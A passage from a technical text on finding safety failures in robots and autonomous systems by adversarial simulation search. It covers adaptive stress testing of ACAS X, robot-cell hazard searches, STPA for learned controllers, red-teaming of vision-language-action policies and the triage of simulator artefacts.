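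| Algorithm | Suitable when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | Failures are fairly common, or the tester needs a baseline | Hopeless for very rare failures |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The adversary picks from a list of actions, starting from one known state | Can settle on a branch that is dangerous but not the worst |
| Learned policy | Actions are continuous, or there are many starting states | Training may take many runs, and a poor reward teaches the wrong behaviour |
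| Gradient-based search | Parameters are continuous and the score is smooth | Needs derivatives and finds the nearest failure |
| Language model with an optimiser | The dangerous situation depends on context | Depends on what the model thinks of proposing |

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures are always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no automated vehicle could prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. They call every random influence on the system a disturbance, whether it is a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The tester must supply a model *p(x | s)* of how likely disturbance *x* is in state *s*. If *E* is the set of failure states and the run ends at step *T*, the problem is to choose the disturbances that maximise

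*p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁)*, subject to *s_T* being in *E*.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The reward at each step is

- *R_E*, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- *−d*, if the run ends without one, where *d* is how far it was from a failure;
- *log p(x | s)*, if the run has not ended.

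The discount factor is 1, so that early and late disturbances count equally. *R_E* must be large enough, as three invented runs in the robot cell show:

| Run | Likelihood | Its logarithm | Ending | Total if *R_E* = 0 | Total if *R_E* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker jogs in from the front | 0.025 | −3.7 | Collision | −3.7 | 6.3 |
| Worker sprints in backwards | 0.00025 | −8.3 | Collision | −8.3 | 1.7 |
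| Worker walks past | 0.729 | −0.3 | Misses by 2 m | −2.3 | −2.3 |

With *R_E* = 0, the harmless run has the highest total, so the search would settle on it. With *R_E* = 10, both collisions have higher totals than the harmless run, and the collision with the jogger has a higher total than the one with the backwards sprinter.

Lee and colleagues developed the method for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS, and supplied prototypes as compiled software. The testers could not see the software's internal state, so they had the tree search choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A seed always produces the same disturbance, so the search can return to any earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there.

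The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, except when they were following an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. From 100 starting situations with two aircraft, the search found 18 failures. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 situations. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, which is good evidence that the search can find real ones. Plain random simulation found no failures in the same computing time.

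The other 82 two-aircraft situations may still contain failures that the search missed.

A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 of those situations, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22. This fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the 28 runs themselves are more useful. In some of them, ACAS X waited longer before warning the pilots, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast.

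Researchers then applied the method to driving. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a car that starts 35 m from a pedestrian crossing and approaches it at 11.2 m/s, while a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1 m/s. The adversary controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The reward uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of a probability. This distance measures how far a disturbance is from the average, relative to how much each quantity normally varies. A further penalty grows with the final distance between car and pedestrian, so the adversary learns early in the search to move the pedestrian close to the car.

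The signs in that paper's reward are worth checking before implementing it. The general formula subtracts the likelihood term, for which the paper recommends the log probability, so it rewards unlikely disturbances. In the crossing example, the formula subtracts two negative penalty constants, so a pedestrian who stays away from the car would earn a large reward. Lee and colleagues' version has the right signs.

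Koren and colleagues also point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This is true if the search has found the most likely failure, but the bound applies only to individual failures, so a thousand less likely ones may together be more probable.

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck and colleagues applied the method to factory robots but removed the likelihood term. The search therefore gives the same weight to a person jogging and a person sprinting backwards, and someone has to judge afterwards which behavior is more likely.

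### Planted flaws in robot workplaces

To check whether a search works, the tester needs to know which flaws it should find. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* used six simulated cells, each with one deliberate flaw. People who had not worked on the method designed the cells, so that the flaws would not be chosen to suit it. In each run, the simulated worker performed eight actions of 0.2 s each, chosen from 36 combinations of walking and bending. To limit the number of combinations, the actions did not include arm movements. Instead, the program checked at each step whether the worker's arms could reach the robot. Tree search and random sampling each had ten attempts per cell, with up to 320 runs per attempt.

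| Planted flaw | Tree search: average runs needed | Attempts that missed | Random: average runs needed | Attempts that missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16.3 | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| Safety mat covers only the front | 131.6 | 1 | 203.4 | 4 |
| Speed limit protects the body but not the head | 83.1 | 0 | 115.8 | 1 |
| Arm swings out too close to a light curtain | 14.9 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
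| Scanner zone stops only one of two robots | 69.4 | 0 | 174.3 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 |

(Huck's thesis gives 12.8 for the feed opening, but that is the standard deviation.)

Tree search was faster in all six cells. It missed the flaw in one of 60 attempts, compared with seven for random sampling. This difference in misses may be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. The averages count each missed attempt as 320 runs, which understates how many runs random sampling needs.

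A more serious limitation is that the flaws were easy to find. Random sampling needed fewer than 40 runs for two of them and about 200 for the hardest. An experienced engineer would probably notice a mat that covers only the front of a cell. The experiment shows that guidance saves runs on common failures, but it didn't test guidance on a flaw that only one scenario in a million exposes.

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* divides the search into two phases. The program first simulates sequences of actions with normal walking speeds and hand positions. It then takes the sequences with the highest risk scores and adjusts speed and position with the derivative-free Nelder–Mead method. Given 500 runs in the workplace with 266 feasible sequences, this search found an average of 34.0 hazardous sequences over ten attempts, compared with 26.7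 for random sampling. Its worst attempt found more than random sampling's best. With 300 runs, however, it averaged 16.9 and random sampling averaged 17.2.

The way the search divides its runs probably explains the reversal. It reserves up to 60% of them for the first phase. With 500 runs, the first phase can try all 266 sequences, which leaves 234 runs for the optimiser. With 300 runs, the first phase stops after 180 sequences and leaves only 120. A third version picked sequences with probability proportional to their risk scores. It did worse than random sampling with both 300 and 500 runs, because it used many runs on sequences with little chance of causing harm.

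In his thesis, Huck found another case where random sampling did better. He simulated a workplace modelled on a real one in a German car factory, where a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox. Without safeguards, the simulated robot could crush the worker's hand or strike their head, and random sampling found more unsafe sequences than tree search. When Huck added a light curtain with a slow response, tree search found more, and its lead grew as he made the curtain respond faster. His explanation is that random sampling benefits when unsafe behaviour is common, while guidance helps when it is rare.

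His later counts support this. Of the 366 feasible sequences, at least 56 (15%) were unsafe without the light curtain and at least 13 (4%) with it. Also, 500 random runs cover about three quarters of the 366 sequences, so a clever search could add little. With the light curtain, a dangerous sequence probably leads to a collision only at certain speeds, so a search that tries the same sequence repeatedly has an advantage.

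### Searching a simplified model first

Huck's two-level method begins with a model simple enough to search completely, made up of three small state machines for the worker, the robot and the safety rule. It then applies an algorithm from supervisory control theory, a branch of mathematics for designing controllers. The algorithm removes every behaviour that prevents a system from reaching its goal, which Huck defines as a collision. This leaves every event sequence that leads to a collision in the simple model, and the program then tries each one in the detailed simulation.

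The simple model contains no durations. In it, the robot may stop at any time after someone enters the scanner zone, so the algorithm has to consider the case in which the person arrives before the robot stops. The simulation later shows whether that can really happen, so the program passes it only the worker's actions, not the robot's stop. If the program prescribed the order "approach, robot stops, enter", the robot would always stop in time.

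Huck tried the method on both versions of the gearbox workplace and on the workstation where a button overrides the safety stop:

| Workplace | Feasible sequences | Flagged by the simple model | Confirmed in simulation | Not confirmed | Unsafe but not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override button | 17,441 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gearbox, no safeguards | 366 | 83 | 45 | 38 | 11 |
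| Gearbox, slow light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 |

Building the set took at most a second. The limit of 500 runs allowed 22 attempts at each of 22 sequences or six at each of 83, with different walking speeds and hand positions. In all three workplaces, the two-level method found more unsafe sequences than tree search or random sampling with the same number of runs. It did slightly better when it tried extreme values first, such as the fastest walking speed, than when it picked values at random.

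The last column matters most for safety because the program simulates only the sequences that the simple model flags. In one of the missed cases, the worker leaned over the gearbox and pressed the start button with an elbow. Tree search found this collision because the simulation included the worker's elbow, whereas in the simple model people press buttons only on purpose. Making the simple model more cautious produces more false alarms, which take simulation time but are not dangerous. It would not have helped here, because nobody had thought of a worker pressing the button with an elbow. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* suggests dividing the budget between the two-level method and a search that uses only the simulation, and this case is a strong reason to do so.

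The comparison leaves out the time an engineer needs to model the robot and its safeguards as well as the worker. Huck acknowledges that building such a model may be impossible if the robot's behaviour depends on a neural network. The method suits a cell with fixed rules and few modes.

### Checking the search

A search that reports no failures has either met a safe system or failed to do its job. Huck's experiments suggest a procedure for telling these apart before anyone relies on the result:

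1. Copy the simulation and plant several flaws of different difficulty. Somebody other than the person who tunes the search should choose them.
2. Fix the budget in advance, and give random sampling the same one. If the search algorithm itself needs much computing, compare equal computing times, as Lee and colleagues did.
3. Repeat both searches with at least ten random seeds. Record how many attempts miss each flaw, how many runs the others need and how many kinds of failure they find.
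4. Make the flaws rarer until the search starts to miss them, as Huck did with the light curtain.
5. Remove the planted flaws and search again. Any failure that remains is either a real discovery or an error in the simulation or the safety rule.

Planted flaws are often easier to find than they look. Suppose the scanner in the robot cell ignores anyone who crouches during the last 2% of the arm's work cycle. If the simulated worker crouches in one run out of five and enters at a random moment, 0.4% of runs expose the flaw, and 500 random runs have an 87% chance of finding it. If the flaw also requires the worker to move faster than 2.8 m/s, and speeds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.0 m/s, the chance drops to 15%. The tester would learn much about a guided search only from the second flaw, because random runs would usually find the first.

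Running a search only once can badly mislead a tester. In the 300-run comparison on the workplace with 266 sequences, random sampling found 9 to 24 hazardous sequences, depending on the attempt, and the guided search found 14 to 19. A tester who ran each method once could have concluded that either was clearly better. Ten successes out of ten still leave some doubt, because a search that misses the flaw a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about one series out of 18. To show with 95% confidence that the search misses a flaw less than 10% of the time, the tester needs 29 successes in a row.

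It also helps to track which situations the runs have covered. Robert Alexander and colleagues proposed a measure of this for autonomous robots, called situation coverage, in 2015. In the cell, two directions of approach, three ranges of speed and four phases of the work cycle give 24 kinds of situation. If a guided search has spent all its runs in three of them, the tester knows that the other 21 are still untested by that search. Covering a situation once does not show that it is safe, but tracking coverage can reveal that a search is stuck even when its risk scores look good.

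| Sign of a stuck search | Likely cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best score stops rising, but no run breaks the safety rule | A local maximum, such as contact with a slow part of the arm | Restart elsewhere, or raise the constant *c* in tree search |
| Different seeds end with very different best scores | Several local maxima | More seeds, or a group of scenarios that repel each other |
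| Nearly all runs begin with the same few actions | Too little exploration | Reserve a share of the runs for random actions |
| The total reward keeps rising, but failures do not | The adversary collects rewards for near misses | Reward only the highest score of each run |
| Every failure is a variant of the first | The search returns to what worked | Exclude that failure and search again |
| Random sampling finds failures that the guided search misses | The score or the simple model leaves something out | Examine those failures and correct the score or model |

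These remedies can also weaken the search, because more exploration leaves fewer runs for refining a promising scenario, and excluding a known failure can hide a worse one that begins in the same way. After any such change, the tester should repeat the check with the planted flaws, because a setting that gets the search unstuck in one workplace may make it little better than random in another.

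## Testing robots whose controllers are learned

The simulated arms in Huck's experiments follow fixed programs, so when a search finds a collision, an engineer can read the program to see why the arm was moving. A robot that has learned its behaviour has no such program, which makes both the hazard analysis and the search harder.

### Why a neural network resists ordinary analysis

Engineers usually build a robot's controller from separate parts. One part recognises objects, another plans a path and a third drives the motors. Each has its own specification, so engineers can list the ways it could fail and test it alone. A network trained end to end instead turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. It may steer a drone around trees reliably, but it has no separate part for handling trees that engineers could take out and inspect.

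The network's behaviour can also change when conditions differ from those in training, and it is hard to guess which differences matter. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 demonstrations, with varied objects and positions, to train a robot arm to pick up objects. The arm succeeded in about 65% of attempts. A person standing closer to the table than in training made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%.

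Suppose the owners of the invented robot cell replace the arm's program with a network. The scanner and the safety controller don't depend on the network, so they stop the arm as before. The monitored floor at the side is still too short. But the danger of the arm pinning a worker against the bench (H2) is now harder to assess. A fixed program moves the arm past the bench at the same height every time, so an engineer can measure the gap. With a network, the height may depend on what the camera sees, such as an unfamiliar tool on the bench.

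### Dividing the mission instead of the controller

*RL-STPA* divides the network's mission into phases because the network itself cannot be divided into parts. Its example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 m of the target. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the target, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

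The developers trained the network on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. They then split the mission into take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. For each phase, the analyst treats what the drone does as if it were a single command and applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The published analysis covers obstacle avoidance:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
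| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The drone approaches an obstacle and does not steer away. | Too close to an obstacle |
| Given when it does harm | The drone swerves although there is no obstacle. | No recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Too late | The drone steers away without enough time to clear the obstacle. | Too close to an obstacle |
| Too weak | The drone steers away but not far enough. | Too close to an obstacle |

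The last type concerns the strength of a command rather than its duration, which suits a network that issues a new command at every time step.

To find out how these actions could occur, the developers tested the phase on its own. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a target on the other side. They flew it 20 times in each condition. So few flights leave the success rates uncertain, so the last column gives their 95% confidence intervals.

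| Wind | Successful flights | Success rate | Compatible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 19–64% |

The drop at 9 m/s is too large to be due to chance, but the further drop at 18 m/s could be due to chance. In still air with a cluster of three trees, 18 of 20 flights succeeded, which is too close to the result for one tree to show that clusters are harder.

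The success rate also leaves out safety violations. In still air with a single tree, all 20 flights reached the target, yet the drone broke the 0.25 m limit. The developers still conclude that it is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles resemble those in training. That conclusion is hard to accept because the drone violated one of their own safety constraints in the easiest condition and one flight in 20 failed at 4.5 m/s.

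The method uses a grid search, which tries fixed values of each disturbance. The developers list ranges for seven disturbances: sensor noise, blocked view, sensor delay, motor lag, motor noise, wind and fog. Five values of each would make 78,125 combinations, or more than 1.5 million flights at 20 per combination. The published results cover six conditions and 120 flights.

A grid search also does not use earlier results to choose the next test. The drone's success rate falls somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and nobody tested the speeds in between. If the rate falls steadily, an adaptive search could test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the drop, and narrow the gap to about 0.6 m/s in three steps. The developers plan to add adaptive search, but for now the method combines hazard analysis with a grid search rather than a learned adversary.

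They attribute the failures in wind mainly to manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. This describes the flight paths but does not explain why the network produced them. The developers suspected that the drone had trained with too little wind and retrained it with more, but they did not report the results.

### Looking for causes in the training

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that apply STPA to systems that learn. Only two of those papers covered the development of the system as well as its operation, and only four produced test cases. The review also proposes DeepSTPA, an extended version of STPA that adds to the control structure the layers inside the network and the development process, from preparing the data or simulator to training and evaluation.

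When the hazard analysis includes the development process, a developer can also commit an unsafe control action. In the team's example of an automatic emergency brake, a developer might leave one of the goals out of the reward. Inside the network, a layer might scan the image too coarsely and lose detail. The network also estimates a value for each action and selects the action with the highest, and these estimates might be wrong. Suppose that braking hard is worth 8 and coasting 6. If the network estimates 9 for coasting, the car does not brake.

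Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but more expensive and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgements, and they report no hazard counts or braking tests. Some of the requirements DeepSTPA produces are very general. One is to reuse stored experience during training, although the training they describe already includes a store for this purpose.

The drone flights show that wind causes failures but don't explain why. DeepSTPA identifies possible causes, but it doesn't show that they lead to failures. An engineer could combine the two methods by using DeepSTPA to list conditions the training left out, such as strong wind or unusual obstacles, and then adding each one as a parameter in the search.

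### Task failure and physical harm

Tests of vision-language-action models usually report how often the robot completes its task. This does not measure safety, because success and safety can occur in any combination. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf:

| | No safety rule broken | Safety rule broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed | The cup is on the shelf. | The cup is on the shelf, but the arm knocked over a bottle on the way. |
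| Task not completed | The arm stops before it reaches the cup. | The arm drops the cup. |

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked robots against safety rules in 200 simulated household tasks. Depending on the model, 6–21% of the successful runs broke a rule. A robot can also look safe because it does very little. Before any training on these tasks, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model handled a relevant object in only 41% of runs. It broke a rule in 54% of those, which is 22% of all runs, so the robot appears safe in 78% of runs.

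A model can complete more tasks than another and still be less safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tasks, but each broke at least one rule in 18–28% of its runs. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was almost 25 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but 72% of its runs were safe, compared with 77% of OpenVLA-7B's.

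Some hazards appear only after the robot has finished. For example, a robot that sets a cup on the edge of a shelf would pass a test that ends when the cup touches the shelf. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks whether the robot leaves anything unstable or otherwise unsafe.

A robot can still break a rule without causing harm. Fan and colleagues' rules include limits of 200 N on contact force and 5 mm on the movement of any object that is not part of the task. Pushing a sponge 6 mm would break the second limit but hurt nobody. The simulated scenes also contain no people, so no run could injure anyone.

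### A search that begins with hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, start from four categories of physical hazard:

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to household objects | The arm knocks over a wine bottle. |
| Misuse of a dangerous item | The gripper picks up a knife. |
| Damage to the robot | The arm keeps pushing against something that blocks it, with a force of over 100 N. |
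| Harm to the surroundings | The robot turns on the stove and puts a book on it. |

The test scenes combine these categories with three timing patterns. A violation can be a single event, build up through repetition, or require two events in a particular order, as with the stove and the book. The combinations give ten groups of scenes, all based on LIBERO tasks.

The program first runs the robot in an ordinary scene and records the path of its gripper. It then adds one object, such as a bottle, near a place where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth. If the expected violation does not occur, the program moves the object and runs the scene again. With *p* as the object's position and *q* as the relevant point on the gripper's path, the new position is

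*pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + α(q − pₖ) / |q − pₖ|*,

where *α* is normally 1 cm. For collisions, *q* is the point on the path nearest to the object, and for unwanted grasps it is the nearest place where the gripper closed. A bottle 4 cm from the path would therefore be on it after four moves. If a move would put the bottle inside a plate, the program halves the step. The robot's instruction stays the same throughout.

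With up to ten such moves, the search caused the intended violation in 65% of trials with OpenVLA, the weakest of six models, and in 95.5% with π0.5. The results for the ten groups average about 95% for single events, 94% for repeated ones and 77% for ordered pairs. (The paper's text gives 66.1% for ordered pairs, but none of the ten groups has an average that low.)

These percentages do not measure how often a household robot would do such things, because the program puts the object where the robot is likely to meet it. Before any adjustment, the starting positions caused the violation in 39–57% of single trials, depending on the model.

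The more capable models were also more vulnerable. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its ordinary tasks, while an improved version completed 97.1% and had a violation rate of 90.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better may be more likely to behave unsafely. A simpler explanation, based on the design of the search, is that a robot that follows the same path every time will consistently hit any object in its way.

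The team intended every task to remain possible after adding the object. In one of the ten groups, though, no model completed any task, because the robots went for the added object instead of the right one. Across all groups, the robot in most unsafe runs either completed its task or at least handled a relevant object, so the violations were not just the result of aimless movement.

The team also ran two of the models on real Franka arms. In three pick-and-place tasks, the arms normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. In ten trials per task with a knife on the target object or cups in the way, they picked up the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time. Such failures therefore also occur outside the simulator.

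Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can find only the kinds of violation they defined beforehand. Their list is for households in general and does not come from analysing a particular robot in a particular place. None of the four categories is injury to a person. A knife in the gripper is a hazard, but whether it cuts anyone depends on who is nearby, and the test does not include bystanders.

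### Searches for task failure

Three other projects search for situations in which the robot fails at its task. They do not begin with hazards, but their methods could be useful to someone who does.

**Varied surroundings.** A quality-diversity search collects many failures that differ from one another instead of looking for the single worst. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search to change 25 settings of a simulated scene, including the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colour of the table. If a change contradicts the robot's instruction, the program corrects it. For "pick up the bowl next to the plate", it would move a distant bowl back towards the plate.

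The program runs each scene four times and sorts it into one of 10,000 boxes according to the network's internal activity at the start of the run, so scenes that the network processes similarly share a box. Each box has a threshold *t*, which starts at 0. A scene with failure rate *f* scores *f* − *t*, and if *f* is above *t*, the threshold then rises by a tenth of the difference. If every scene in a box has a failure rate of 0.75, the first scores 0.75 but the eleventh scores only 0.26. The search therefore scores higher if it looks for a different kind of failure.

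The team compared this search with random changes and with a search that only maximises failures. Each method had 3,200 runs per model. The table shows how often the original models succeeded in scenes from each method:

| Model | Standard scenes | Random changes | Search for failures only | Quality-diversity search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0-FAST | 97% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
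| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 55% | 38% |

The figures are low partly because the team kept only scenes in which the robot both failed and succeeded at least once in four runs. For π0-FAST, even random changes gave harder scenes than the quality-diversity search did. The main advantage of that search is variety, since its scenes looked more different from one another for all three models. For π0.5, the most robust model, it also found the largest number of suitable scenes. *FATE-VLA* (2026) also combines variety with a prediction of which scenes will fail, and reports more failures, and more kinds of failure, than with random scenes on four models.

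Zhao and colleagues discard scenes in which every run fails because they want successful runs for retraining. Safety testers should keep these scenes, since they may be impossible but may also be the most dangerous ones. The team's trials with a real Kinova arm tested whether retraining had helped, so they do not show whether the failures found in simulation also occur on the real robot.

**Altered shapes.** *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes the shape of the object a robot has to handle. The program represents the object as a surface of small triangles, holds some points fixed and moves others. A person or a vision-language model chooses the points. The program tests a group of altered shapes in simulation, keeps those that cause the most failures and alters them again.

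For a program that plans grasps for 22 household objects, the search reduced the success rate by an average of 76% of its original value, so a rate of 80% would fall to about 19%. With only small changes allowed, the reduction was still 58%. Random changes to the same kind of points achieved a 65% reduction, so most of the effect did not depend on a clever search.

The team then printed some of the shapes in plastic and tried them on real robots:

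| Task | Trials per shape | Success with the original | Success with altered shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a plug | 40 | 90% | 22.5% and 55% |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

This is the most direct check on real robots among the three projects, because the robots had to handle the same shapes that the search found.

Majumdar and colleagues predict failures without simulating any movement. An image model edits photographs taken at the start of ordinary runs, for example by changing the light or adding a rubbish bin, and a vision-language model discards poor edits. The program then compares the network's internal response to each edited picture with its responses to normal ones, and flags the picture if they differ by more than a threshold.

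The team sets the threshold so that the program flags normal pictures at the same rate as the robot normally fails. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program flags 35% of normal pictures. If it then flags 80 of 100 pictures with blue light, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%.

In more than 500 trials with a real Kuka arm, the team tested these predictions for two policies and 12 changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which conditions to test first, but not to replace the tests. The method also cannot detect changes that are not visible to a camera, such as a heavier object.

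One of the 12 changes was a person standing near the table. The experiment measured whether the person's presence made the arm worse at picking things up, so an arm that grasped the object but hit the person on the way would have counted as a success.

### Adding hazards to a search for failures

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the use of edited images to safety. The team trained a video model on robot recordings to generate what the robot's cameras would show as the arms move. For the safety tests, a language model kept only scenes with at least one hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass. The request to the robot also had to be ambiguous, for example "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle.

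The team found potentially unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples of it on a real robot. Across more than 1,600 real trials, the video model ranked versions of the robot's controller well by task success, but its predicted success rates were too low. These rankings do not show how often a predicted dangerous movement would happen on a real robot.

The table compares the projects by what they start from and what they count:

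| Source | Starts from hazards? | What changes | What counts as a failure | Check on a real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RL-STPA* | Yes, from STPA | Wind and trees | An unsuccessful flight, with separation tracked as well | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, from a general list | Position of one added object | A specific unsafe event | Similar scenes |
| Gemini Robotics Team | Yes, one or more in each scene | Picture of the scene, and the request | Unsafe behaviour in a generated video | Selected examples |
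| Zhao and colleagues | No | 25 settings of the scene | Task failure | Retrained models only |
| Goel and colleagues | No | Shape of the object | Task failure | Printed shapes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | No | Picture of the scene | Predicted task failure | Over 500 trials |

An engineer with a hazard list could adapt the simulation-based searches for task failure by changing what they measure. For example, the quality-diversity search could still sort scenes as it does now but score them by contact force instead of failure rate. The search over shapes could look for workpieces that the gripper drops from a height. Without such a change, these searches score a dropped casting the same as a harmless missed grasp, and they miss every run in which the robot completes its task dangerously.

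To search for H2 in the invented cell with a learned controller, the engineers could keep the clamping-force score and vary the tools on the bench, the lighting and the shape of the workpiece, with a simulated hand resting on the bench. They should also record how often the arm reaches the bench, because some lighting may cause the network to stop the arm halfway, and the controller could then pass every test.

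## Deciding which discovered failures matter

A search can return hundreds of failed runs. Some come from errors in the simulator, some repeat one another, and some involve behaviour that no real person would show. Before correcting the robot, an engineer should ask six questions about each failure:

1. Is it an artefact, meaning that an error in the simulator or the safety rule produced it?
2. Could it happen in the real workplace?
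3. Could any robot have avoided it?
4. Is it new, or a variant of a failure already on the list?
5. Which hazard in the analysis does it belong to?
6. How severe would the harm be?

Engineers can discard a discovered failure if it is a simulation artefact or if it could not happen in practice. Checking for these first saves work, because nobody then has to rate the severity of a collision caused by a hole in the simulated floor. Severity and the other considerations only help engineers decide what to do about the failures that remain.

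### Errors in the simulator and in the rule

Artefacts can outnumber real failures. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from simulated traffic into 230 valid failures of the driving system, 299 plausible high-risk events without a confirmed failure, and 690 artefacts (57%), such as an emergency stop at a gap in the simulator's road map. The events consisted of 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking, so the totals suggest that all the artefacts were braking events. Counting all 1,219 events as failures would have overstated the number of failures about fivefold.

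The safety rule can also be wrong. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone by changing its flight mode at awkward moments. A decision tree labelled each simulated flight as passed, failed or invalid (the intended situation never arose). The tree labelled 77 of the 11,160 flights as failed, and the team reduced these to 11 distinct cases. Three of the 11 were false alarms, because the autopilot treats several commands as the same hovering mode and the tree had no rule for this.

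An engineer can catch many artefacts by replaying the run with the same random seed and a smaller time step, and by looking for objects that pass through each other. Comparing quantities that should change together also helps. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a simulated car that barely leaned during sharp sideways accelerations. A real car leans more as sideways acceleration rises, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff.

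### Replaying a failure in a second simulator

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, call a failure simulator-agnostic if it also occurs in other simulators with equivalent capabilities. They tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators and repeated each replay five times, because the same test can give different results even in one simulator. Only 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches also occurred in the other two simulators. When the search used two simulators at once, 70% also occurred in the third, but those failures had already passed one cross-check. For one of the lane-keeping systems, the best single-simulator search found about as many confirmed failures as the best pair. Searching in one simulator and then replaying the failures in others is therefore a reasonable choice.

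The results are worse when one simulator is much simpler than the other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 592 driving scenarios in a fast, simplified simulator and a detailed one. According to a footnote, the detailed simulator confirmed 6.5% of the fast simulator's failures for one driving system and 9.3% for the other. The main text contradicts the footnote on whether false alarms or missed failures were more common, and if the text is right, the figures are 11.3% and 25.4%. Either way, roughly three quarters or more of the fast simulator's failures did not recur in the detailed one. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and produced no confirmed failures.

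SimFusion reduces this waste by training a classifier to predict where the fast and detailed simulators will agree, and using the detailed one for everything else. In the same time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. The classifier still made mistakes. When the team reran a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

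A failure that disappears in a second simulator may still be real, because the second simulator may leave out its cause. SimFusion's fast simulator for one of the driving systems supplies the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor readings. A simulator like that could not reproduce a collision that happens in the invented robot cell because the scanner detects dark overalls too late. Before discarding a severe failure, the engineer should find out what differs between the two runs.

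### The pedestrian who walks into a stopped car

Early versions of adaptive stress testing rewarded a collision no matter who caused it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, with a test in which two cars approached a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. The search returned 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. The car could not have prevented any of these failures, and because all 25 were versions of the same event, they were no more useful than one.

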